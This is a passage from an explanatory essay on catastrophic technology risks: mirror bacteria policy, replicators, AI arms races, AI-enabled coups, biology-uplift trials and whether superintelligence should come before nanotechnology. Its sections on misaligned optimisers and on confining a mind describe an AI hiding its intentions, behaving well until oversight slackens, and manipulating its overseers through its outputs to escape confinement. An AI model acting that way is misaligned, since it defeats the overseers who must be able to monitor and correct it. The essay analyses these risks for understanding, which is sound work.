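The United States Government (2026) made the firmest decision so far on 20 July, when it prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes biological agents more harmful. A footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category. Institutions that fail to recognise and report such work can lose their current funding and be barred from new federal life-science funds for up to five years. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed instructions. The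 policy doesn't stop privately funded research. According to the policy, stopping that research would require further legislation. It also doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern.

Eleven days later, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses. That overlooks the American funding ban, but no international ban exists. RAND, a research organisation, argues in a strategy summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that governments can't wait and adapt, because the result of the first successful experiment might already be impossible to contain. It recommends that the United States work openly with other scientific powers, especially China, since secrecy could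 start the competition everyone needs to avoid.

### Replicators and misaligned optimisers

Many warnings about AI concern a misaligned optimiser, a system that effectively pursues a goal its makers didn't intend. Such a system could harm people without any hostility, as gray goo could by eating forests and farms. Yudkowsky has written that an AI need neither love nor hate people to harm them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else.

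A replicator doesn't choose its actions based on what it expects people to do. Gray goo would give off heat whether or not a satellite was overhead to detect it, while a capable AI system might wait for the satellite to fail before acting. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes AI deception as a system misleading people about "what it knows, intends, or can do", and a replicator has no beliefs or intentions to hide.

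Evolution can produce something that looks like deception. Some bacteria coat themselves in molecules that resemble those of their host, and many have become resistant to antibiotics. These traits arise through random variation over many generations, and each change normally has to help the bacteria when it occurs. A mind that plans, by contrast, can accept a loss now for a gain later, or behave well for years because it expects people to become less watchful.

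In other respects replicators are worse than AI. People can train an AI system, question it and try to change its goals before giving it any power, but nobody could train mirror bacteria in the soil not to infect wheat. An AI system also depends, at least at first, on computers and electricity that people supply, while mirror bacteria might find all they need in nature. A misaligned AI that could copy itself onto other computers would combine the dangers of AI and replicators.

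### Confining a mind

Drexler expected superhuman machines, but he thought people could confine them and safely examine and use their results. Vinge disagreed, and in his 1993 essay he called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner would find a way out over years of the prisoner's own time. If the masters took one minute to answer a message, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan the next one. Vinge called a human-like mind running faster "weak superhumanity", and he expected a mind of a better kind to be much harder to confine.

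A perfectly sealed AI couldn't escape just by thinking faster, but it would also be useless, because people would get nothing from it. For Drexler's plan to work, information has to come out and people have to act on it, and a clever AI could use that information to influence them.

Containment that works for machines or microbes may fail for an AI. Researchers can study bacteria while keeping them sealed in a laboratory, but using an AI means acting on its messages, and a useful message may also be dangerous. Drexler's approach is most convincing when a result is hard to find but easy to check, such as a mathematical proof that a computer can verify line by line. It is much less convincing for the design of a molecular machine with billions of parts, because people who could check every part for hidden functions would hardly need the AI to design it.

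Vinge also considered building rules into the mind itself, which is comparable to making a bacterium depend on a laboratory nutrient. He thought that rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous version. The Foresight guidelines have less of this problem because owners do not need a nanofactory that can feed itself in the wild, so its makers would have little commercial reason to remove the restriction.

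## Weapons, arms races and concentrated power

Most safeguards against accidents don't work against people who mean to cause harm. A weapons maker could design a replicator that doesn't depend on a factory ingredient, and a terrorist could ignore a moratorium. Governments could also cause disaster without meaning to, by racing to arm themselves or by finding that they can rule without their citizens' cooperation.

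### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

Bill Joy, a computer scientist and cofounder of Sun Microsystems, gave the best-known warning about the danger from individuals in his Wired article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). In the twentieth century, nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons usually required large programmes. Joy expected genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to require none of these, so a few people with the right knowledge could cause enormous harm, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Self-replication would make the harm worse, because an engineered organism, unlike a bomb, can keep spreading after its release.

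Drexler proposed an active shield of nanomachines that would protect living things from dangerous replicators, much as an immune system protects a body. Joy objected that immune systems sometimes attack the body, and that a shield this powerful might attack the biosphere. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic option, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

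Joy thought biological weapons showed that relinquishment could work. The United States gave them up without waiting for other countries, because they were hard to develop but, once developed, would be easy for hostile states and terrorists to copy. An international treaty banned them in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty still has no inspection system. Joy knew that verifying relinquishment would be difficult. Companies would use the new technologies so widely that inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets.

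Others thought relinquishment was hopeless. *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), a reply to Joy, argued that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better response. Vinge had argued in 1993 that bans on automation would fail even if every government feared the outcome. He reasoned that each advance brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

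Vinge's argument is weaker when a technology offers little advantage. The United States already had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones, so it lost little. Scientists can likewise give up mirror bacteria and keep most of the useful research on mirror molecules. General-purpose AI is much harder to give up because it brings in money and helps with medicine. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that people use the same information to create biological weapons and vaccines.

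In 2000, Joy thought nanotechnology's breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely" within 20 years, but it had not happened by 2020. Biology fits his warning better, because equipment has become cheaper and the genetic sequences of many dangerous microbes are public.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom described a similar worry more generally in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they first change how they govern themselves. Devastation here means, for example, the death of at least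 15% of the world's population.

The condition about government refers to three features of the present world. Police can't reliably prevent crimes by individuals and small groups, states can't reliably solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them too. In Bostrom's main example, nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make from common materials. He thought civilisation would probably not have survived their discovery in that case.

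The argument depends on multiplying a large number by a small one. If each of N people could build such a weapon, and each would use it with probability w, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − w)ᴺ

Suppose each person able to build a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking with it. If 100,000 people can build it, the chance of an attack is about 10%. If that number grows to 10 million, and people are no more violent than before, the expected number of attackers is ten and an attack is practically certain.

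The formula treats ability and willingness as unrelated, but so far they seem to be linked. David Manheim, who runs a research group on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Most people don't want to commit it, and the few who do rarely have the expertise to build a biological weapon. Dario Amodei of Anthropic worries that AI could change this by giving malicious but otherwise average people the skills they lack.

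The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists and wanted to kill on a huge scale, but its attempted biological attacks failed. In 1995 it killed 13 people in Tokyo with nerve gas.

Critics of Bostrom's hypothesis object most strongly to the remedy. He considered a system to stop every potential attacker, in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious behaviour, and officers check what it flags. He didn't recommend building this now, and he acknowledged that it could support a tyranny. It might also make a tyranny permanent, since it could detect any attempt to overthrow the regime. Manheim raised a different objection in 2020, arguing that an increasingly complex and interdependent civilisation could become fragile enough to collapse without a black ball.

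The hypothesis is also difficult to test. It sets no date, so each year without a catastrophe is compatible with it. But researchers can measure whether a new technology increases the number of people able to do something dangerous, which is one part of the hypothesis.

### What the laboratory trials found

By 2025, AI models were outscoring experts on written biology tests. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. These tests don't show whether a beginner with an AI model can do the laboratory work.

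*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus. Staff taught them safety but no laboratory techniques.

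On the main measure, finishing three core tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference is well within what chance would produce. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells, 69% against 55%, but this difference just missed statistical significance. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it may look. Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to complete more steps of each task. But a real attacker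 would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants didn't have to do.

Inaccurate advice from the models held the beginners back, as did their lack of hands-on skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models had often been wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so some of the protection that the trial seemed to show has probably gone.

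Other results are mixed. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that access to AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute also said that novices in its internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI. Reflection, an AI company, tested whether its Beam model or another model, Kimi K3, helped beginners plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Its *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, concluded that neither gave them material help. But the trial was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and nobody did any laboratory work, and it can't rule out a moderate effect.

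Overall, the evidence suggests that AI in 2025 didn't give beginners the skills of a virologist. It is less informative about what AI in late 2026 could do for a trained biologist with bad intentions. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence of an AI system starting a biological weapons project on its own. Terrorists do use AI for conventional weapons. Cambridge researchers found that militants of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had used several chatbots for purposes that included designing explosive devices, according to The Irish Times.

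AI can be easier to control than the freely copied knowledge Joy describes. Nobody can monitor everyone who reads a published genome, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests, check who its customers are and close accounts. The company loses this control if it publishes the model for anyone to download. Governments have so far chosen control over relinquishment. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Its job is to speed up medical research as well as to prevent misuse.

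A trained person could attempt a biological attack with present technology, so an attack requires no singularity in either sense. If it devastated civilisation, it could itself count as a singularity in the broad sense.

### Arsenals that double

The physicist Mark Gubrud argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that molecular manufacturing would end the stability that nuclear weapons had created. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side can hope to win a war. A country that already has thousands of warheads gains little by building more. Factories that copy themselves would change this, because a country that started building weapons slightly before its rival could soon have many times as many.

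Gubrud pointed out that each generation of copying a country misses leaves it with about half its rival's forces. If one side starts a time d before the other and both double every T, the leader's advantage is

leader's forces ÷ follower's forces = 2^(d/T)

The table applies this to the doubling times of several kinds of industry.

| Doubling time | Advantage from starting a day earlier | Advantage from starting a month earlier |
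|---|---|---|
| 15 years (industry in Hanson's figures) | About 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 1 year (roughly Binder's automated economy) | 0.2% | 6% |
| 12 hours (Phoenix's nanofactory) | 4 to 1 | Resources run out first |
| 15 minutes (Gubrud's fast replicators) | Resources run out first | Resources run out first |

In an ordinary arms race, a country can wait a month to see what its rival is doing, but with nanofactories it might have to decide within hours. Gubrud thought even an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a surprise attack to succeed.

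Growth would stop once the leader ran out of materials and energy, and a rival with equal resources would then catch up in about the time between their starts. This temporary advantage makes the situation more dangerous, because the leader would have to use it quickly or lose it, while the follower might attack before the gap widened.

Gubrud expected danger even between equally matched sides. Each side's weapons would fill the oceans and the space around the Earth, close to the other side's. An attacker could order all its weapons to fire at the same moment, and the defender couldn't spread a warning faster than light. The closer together the weapons were, the less time anyone would have to respond. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom calls this kind of vulnerability "safe first strike", meaning that a technology gives powerful states a reason to attack first, even if none of them wants to destroy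 civilisation.

Nuclear weapons might not prevent this. Gubrud thought nanotechnology could provide deep shelters for whole populations, huge numbers of interceptors, and insect-sized devices that could secretly disable an enemy's missiles. A country that feared losing its deterrent might build far more warheads, perhaps millions. He noted that the Cuban missile crisis came only 13 years after the first Soviet atomic test.

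Gubrud's calculation leaves out the work of designing weapons. A useful arsenal needs many finished designs, tested against an enemy who is also changing. The need for feedstock and power would also slow the growth, and a buildup that used much of a country's electricity would be difficult to hide. Gubrud thought treaties could work by checking that countries hadn't built huge arsenals or the facilities for making them. He also wanted a ban on weapons in orbit and, eventually, a single international security system.

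There is not yet a new class of nanotechnology weapons to ban. *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* (Kosal) says the suggestion that nanotechnology would produce one able to alter world politics "remains to be realized".

Gubrud explained at the time that much of his argument applies to AI without nanotechnology. During the Cold War, the need for human workers limited how fast countries could produce weapons, because people got tired, made mistakes and resisted going to war. Machines that could replace human brains in mines, factories and command posts would remove those limits. A fully automated industry would also replicate itself, though much more slowly than molecular machines would.

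The table suggests that the danger Gubrud described needs very fast copying, which would probably be a singularity in the broad sense. If an automated economy doubled every year, a country that started a month earlier would have only 6% more factories than its rival, which gives it little reason to attack. But fear of very fast copying could do damage earlier, because a government might attack to stop a rival from developing it.

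### Two states racing to build a mind

In his 1998 replies to commentators, Vinge agreed with Sandberg that even nuclear war would probably have little long-term effect on technological progress. One of the few developments he considered truly deadly was a sudden leap to superintelligence during an arms race. He imagined two states with military programmes to build a superhuman mind, both convinced that whoever finished first would win permanently. They would spy on each other with increasingly advanced technology and take very large risks in the final hours. He thought this "might be a real extinction event".

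In Gubrud's race, the danger comes from the enemy's weapons. Vinge's race adds the danger that a country might skip steps to finish first. A hastily built army of machines might be a bad army, but a hastily built superintelligence might pursue the wrong goal, and then both sides would lose.

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman later modelled such a race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's choice determines the probability of a disaster. More teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. Knowing how close rivals are can also increase it, because teams then take more risks. By this reasoning, Vinge's spies would make the race more dangerous. The model assumes that the first AI to be finished decides everything, and the danger is much lower if second place is nearly as good.

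The race only requires governments to believe that a singularity is near, whether or not one occurs in the strict sense that Vinge's outcome requires. The same distinction holds for nanotechnology. A country that lost a race to build nanofactories could still make peace with the winner, but it might be impossible for anyone to make peace with a superintelligence that had escaped its makers' control.

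### Whether the first owner could rule everyone

An arms race is most dangerous if the winner would rule the world. In August 1997 members of the Extropians, an email group interested in future technology, argued about whether the winner of a nanotechnology race would. Bostrom expected the first country with nanotechnology to dominate the world. In *Goo prophylaxis* (Feynman, 1997), the computer scientist Carl Feynman granted that an ordinary army against advanced diamond-like machines would be like a bear against a helicopter gunship. But he thought such machines would not appear suddenly, because nanotechnology covers a range of abilities and several countries already had some of them. Yudkowsky thought three or four nanotechnology powers might be about as stable as the nuclear powers were, but a hundred would be doomed, as if everyone had a nuclear arsenal.

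In the 1998 exchange, Sandberg listed what a "dominant technology" would have to offer its first owner:

1. No other technology could stop it in practice, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration.
2. The owner would be far enough ahead to prevent anyone from developing the same technology or a competing one.
3. The owner could detect attempts to do so.
4. The owner would be clearly willing to use it to dominate, even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally.

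The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it met none of these conditions fully. It had few bombs at first, it was unwilling to start another war to keep its monopoly, and the first Soviet test came years before American intelligence agencies expected it. Sandberg doubted that nanotechnology or superintelligence would come closer to meeting the conditions, since rival groups and early prototypes would exist long before either was finished.

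Supporters of the opposite view usually assume that one side has a complete set of weapons and the other has none. For example, *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel*, an essay on molecular manufacturing and war, argues that if only one side had nanotechnology, a war might end very quickly and leave the victor in control of the world. If both sides had it, the war could last much longer and kill billions.

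Yudkowsky returned to the question in a 2008 blog post, "Total Nano Domination", where he first asked why nobody had taken over the world with computers. He argued that a company that makes better software still has to buy chips and electricity from others, so it can't keep all the benefits of its improvements or speed up its suppliers. A nanofactory could make its own parts and solar cells, so its owner could improve the whole system without outside help.

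But Yudkowsky didn't think this would be enough for a takeover. Self-copying comes in degrees, since machines might make 50%, 90% or 99% of their own parts. By the time one country had machines that could copy themselves from raw materials, others would probably have machines that could do so from prepared ingredients, and all of them would still have nuclear missiles. A week's lead in self-copying would also be of little use without tested weapon designs. He was therefore willing to believe that nanotechnology might arrive without giving anyone a sudden, decisive lead.

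The balance could still be unstable afterwards. Today a battery that is 50% better in the laboratory may take years to reach an army, because someone has to build a factory to make it. If every country could rebuild its equipment at once, a single laboratory result might cause an international crisis.

He then supposed that researchers could copy human brains into computers, and that one team succeeded a day before the rest. With nanotechnology to build the computers, the copies might think 10,000 times faster than people and get more than a year of work done in the first hour. If they used that work to become ten times faster, they would do another 11 years' worth in the second hour. A one-day lead could then be decisive, though it is worth little to a team that has only factories. Yudkowsky didn't expect events to follow this path, but used it to show that races become less stable as each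 competitor depends less on outsiders for supplies and research.

This makes dominance through nanotechnology alone look unlikely. Vinge doubted a singularity from nanotechnology alone for much the same reason, that factories don't supply designs. A superintelligence could help meet Sandberg's first three conditions by designing weapons, finding hidden rivals and sabotaging their work, but it couldn't supply the fourth, the owner's willingness. The owner would also have to control the superintelligence. An AI's software is easier to steal than a factory, so a lead in AI could quickly disappear unless the leader had far more computers to run it on.

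Genetic engineering is a poor route to dominance. Vinge worried in 1993 that amplifying individual intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite", but he was thinking mainly of links between people and computers. An elite of edited children would take about two decades to grow up. Sandberg argued that a genetic upper class would form only if the technology spread much more slowly than a human generation, which he considered very unlikely. He compared it with the mobile phone, which almost only rich Swedes had in the 1980s but a large share of Swedes owned by the late 1990s. Editing embryos may spread more slowly than phones did, though, because it requires a clinic and expert staff for every child.

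### Governments that no longer need citizens

Rulers usually depend on workers to produce wealth, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders. In his 1993 essay, Vinge credited Drexler with the idea that, given all nanotechnology could do, governments might decide they "no longer need citizens". Vinge mentioned this as a parallel to human extinction.

Others worried about private elites. In Wired, Joy quoted a passage that had disturbed him when he read it in a book by Kurzweil, before he learned that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. In the passage, a tiny elite controls the machines, and the rest of humanity becomes "superfluous" because nobody needs its work. Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes but thought the reasoning deserved an answer. Gubrud likewise feared that nanotechnology would end wage labour and leave city populations stranded. The outcomes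 he listed ranged from mass deportation to paternalistic rule over "surplus" people, though he thought a peaceful age of plenty was also possible.

Nanofactories alone wouldn't bring this about, because most work isn't manufacturing. A government with unlimited factories would still need doctors, teachers, engineers and police, who can strike or refuse orders. Drexler's remark applies more directly to AI that can do these people's jobs.

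In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden argued that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. In the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, for example, commanders and troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader with AI soldiers and officials might not face such refusals, especially if someone had secretly built the AI systems to obey one person.

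Citizens could lose influence without a coup. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments respond to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes and cooperation, and that this pressure would weaken as machines took over the work. Each step could look reasonable, as when a ministry saves money by replacing clerks with software.

Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can get most of their income without taxing their citizens' work. Several Gulf monarchies have used oil money to provide generous services without giving up power. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Citizens may therefore keep their rights after the state stops depending on their labour, if the institutions protecting those rights are already strong. But even oil states, including Norway, still depend on their people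 in ways that a fully automated state would not, such as needing them as soldiers and officials.

Machines that matched ordinary workers would be enough to make citizens dispensable in this way, without superintelligence. If citizens permanently lost power, that would be a singularity in the broad sense, even if the economy grew slowly and daily life stayed comfortable.

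## Which technology comes first, and what it does to the others

A singularity without superintelligence might not last long. If nanofactories remade the economy and people then used them to build thinking machines, superintelligence would arrive anyway. The time between the two events would depend on how much each technology helps to create the others.

### From nanofactories to machine minds

In his 1998 comments on Vinge, where he denied that nanotechnology alone would be a singularity, Bostrom also argued that either technology would fairly soon lead to the other. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. In the opposite direction, his argument runs like this:

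1. Molecular manufacturing makes it easy to build computers more powerful than a human brain.
2. Researchers use them to develop intelligence from scratch, with methods such as neural networks. Bostrom's intuition was that this would work fairly soon, perhaps within a few years.
3. If the software problem proves very hard, researchers scan the brains of outstanding people and run the copies faster than the originals.
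4. If nobody can do that either, superintelligence has to wait until one of the two methods works.

So nanotechnology could transform the world for a long time without superintelligence only if both methods kept failing.

The hardware would probably not cause a delay. In the discussion of his 2008 post on nanotechnology, Yudkowsky guessed that a cubic metre of nanocomputers drawing a megawatt could run more emulated researchers than there are in a group of living ones. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so computers only as efficient as brains could run 50,000 minds on a megawatt, or five at 10,000 times human speed. A cubic metre of solid diamond weighs 3.5 tonnes, and one of Phoenix's nanofactories could produce that much in about 110 days once somebody had designed the computers.

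Yudkowsky thought that before anyone achieved brain emulation, somebody would use nanocomputers to "brute-force" an AI, relying on computing power instead of understanding, and that the AI would soon end the world. One reader doubted that any realistic amount of computing power would be enough. Another pointed out that IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer already matched common estimates of the brain's processing power, so the missing ingredient was software.

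Later developments suggest that hardware mattered more than this second reader thought. Roadrunner could perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which would have taken Roadrunner more than 120 years. Neural networks became capable largely because developers could train them with far more computing power than a brain-sized machine provides. Bostrom's second step therefore looks sound, but the hardware came from ordinary chip factories, so AI didn't have to wait for nanotechnology.

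The order also affects how sudden the change would be. Yudkowsky noted that if researchers emulated brains before nanocomputers existed, the first copies might run at a hundredth of human speed and give nobody a special advantage. If nanocomputers came first, even a day's lead could be decisive.

### Hall's order

Hall expected AI to come first. In an article for the Foresight Institute around 2009, he guessed that real AI was about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade after that. In another Foresight article, he wrote that engineers already knew roughly what a self-copying factory would look like, while nobody knew how to get a mind to extend itself. But he thought AI would attract more money as it became useful, and that cheaper computers would let many more people experiment.

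Hall also thought AI engineers could greatly shorten the time between the first laboratory nanomachines and important uses for them. His example was a space suit Drexler had imagined, which would need an enormous amount of engineering to work properly and safely. If so, the first nanofactories would appear in a world where AI already did much of the design.

Hall also thought this order was good for safety. People who fear a new technology sometimes say that giving it to humanity is like giving loaded guns to children. He thought this was partly true and would apply to nanotechnology, but that AI, if built well, could give the children "an adult".

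### The case for superintelligence first

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had already made a more careful argument of this kind. It introduced differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. Bostrom started from the premise that somebody will probably develop a banned technology if it is profitable and doesn't need rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may be good enough, but a single breach of a ban on destructive, self-copying nanobots could be fatal.

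Governments and funders may still be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. For nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers could build weapons. For biotechnology, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

He thought superintelligence was especially worth promoting because it could help against many dangers. It could advise on policy and shorten the period between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences. If an assembler came first and defences lagged, he thought other countries might have to use force against any state that refused to restrict it. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception was that it would make copying brains into computers much easier, which would matter if that was a better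 route to superintelligence than AI.

Bostrom (2003) gave a simpler version of the argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Somebody will probably build superintelligence eventually, so people will have to face its risks whichever technology comes first. If nanotechnology comes first, they face its risks and then those of superintelligence, whereas if superintelligence comes first and goes well, it may remove the risks of nanotechnology. He concluded that people should develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

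Let s be the chance that superintelligence ends in disaster and n the chance that nanotechnology does. If a successful superintelligence removes the danger from nanotechnology completely, the chances of avoiding disaster are

nanotechnology first: (1 − n)(1 − s)

superintelligence first: 1 − s

Superintelligence first is always better, provided that s is the same in both cases. But the extra years might let researchers lower the risk of superintelligence to some smaller value s′. Waiting is then better if

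(1 − n)(1 − s′) > 1 − s

Suppose superintelligence has a 30% chance of causing disaster if it comes first, and waiting for it carries a 10% chance of disaster from other technologies in the meantime. Building superintelligence first then gives a 70% chance of avoiding disaster, and waiting is safer if the delay cuts the risk from superintelligence below about 22%. These numbers are invented, but any argument about the order has to compare how much safer a delay makes superintelligence with how much danger builds up in the meantime.

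Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave more weight to the danger of the transition. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains that he distinguished state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a certain condition, from step risk, which comes from a single transition. He judged the state risk of the pre-AI world to be low compared with the step risk of AI. This was a large part of why he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably undesirable. By the same reasoning, it would be bad for nanocomputers to arrive while nobody knew how to make AI safe.

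The guide also records an objection from Kenzi Amodei, based on the "Great Filter". People have seen no sign of civilisations elsewhere in the universe, so something may stop nearly all of them before they spread through space. A runaway AI is a poor explanation, because it would probably spread through space itself. If the filter is some other danger still ahead, waiting would be riskier than Bostrom thought.

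### The case for smarter people first

In 2008 a reader told Yudkowsky that anyone who expected nanocomputers to end the world should want slower AI research and faster work on human intelligence, because smarter people would be more likely to figure out how to build a safe AI. Yudkowsky replied that human enhancement seemed far behind AI and that he wasn't willing to slow down and wait for it.

By 2025 he supported much the same plan. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for a worldwide halt to advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page on the book's website, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, suggests enhancing human intelligence during the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares think people can in principle solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's goals match what its makers intend. But they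 think today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems convincing, much as alchemists couldn't tell that their beliefs about how to make gold were false. Experiments usually correct such mistakes in the end, but a mistake with superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would catch their own errors in time. Such people would have much the same emotions and motives as everyone else, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect of an AI. A related page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, adds that if smarter people sped up science and medicine, there would be less reason to rush towards superhuman AI.

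Yudkowsky and Soares admit this plan is very uncertain. They also say it requires a halt to AI development, because enhanced researchers would need years or decades and couldn't win a race. Scher and colleagues, who also work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a treaty for such a halt. It would prohibit training any AI with more than 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the figure for DeepSeek-R1. It would also prohibit keeping more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, so the two countries would have to lead the halt together and enforce it worldwide. The halt might last for decades, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

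A milder proposal came in July 2026 from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the proposal, said he wants roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, partly to give researchers time to solve alignment. A delay until 2040 wouldn't be long enough for enhancement through embryos, since a child born in 2027 would be only 13 by then. Enhancing adults could be faster but is even less certain to work.

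Smarter people might also build dangerous AI sooner. In the blog essay *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, responds with a reversal test. He argues that making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk of extinction, and that it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were exactly the safest, so raising it probably helps. His first premise is doubtful, because a less intelligent humanity would probably take longer to build superintelligence, and advocates of a halt think such delays save lives.

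Benson-Tilsen's better argument is that good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones. People can build a destructive AI by trial and error, but they may have only one chance to get a superintelligence right, so extra intelligence should help careful people more than careless ones. This argument is more convincing if a halt is in force, because otherwise the extra talent could go to whichever companies pay best.

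### The cost of waiting

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that long delays have a price that advocates of a halt leave out. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from ageing, and superintelligence might cure it. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds and stops ageing, they have about 1,400. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

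(1 − x) · 1400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%.

Bostrom then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. In this model, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He suggests moving quickly until AI is highly capable, then pausing briefly before using it fully.

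These results count only the interests of people alive now. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a longer delay for a small reduction in the risk of extinction. The results also assume that other technologies don't cure ageing first. If ordinary medicine doubled people's remaining 40 years to 80, the threshold would fall only from 97% to 94%. But if genetic engineering halted ageing, people would have about 1,400 years left with or without superintelligence. Superintelligence would then not be worth any risk of extinction unless it also made life better in other ways. A cure for ageing developed without AI would therefore remove most of this argument for haste.

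Advocates of a halt must assume that governments can enforce one for decades, that enhancement works, that enhanced people would use their abilities to make AI safe, and that no other disaster is likely during the wait. Bostrom's case for speed holds only if superintelligence is likely to arrive anyway and its benefits reach ordinary people. If waiting would make superintelligence much safer, his early argument for building it as soon as possible fails.

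### AI's work on proteins

Neither side got the order it wanted, because AI has moved well ahead of nanotechnology and human enhancement with no halt to its development and no agreed way to make superintelligence safe. AI has also begun to help with the other two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes general-purpose models that can design new proteins using only reasoning and code. Scientists already had specialised programs for this, but they can give a general model a new task by changing the written instructions.

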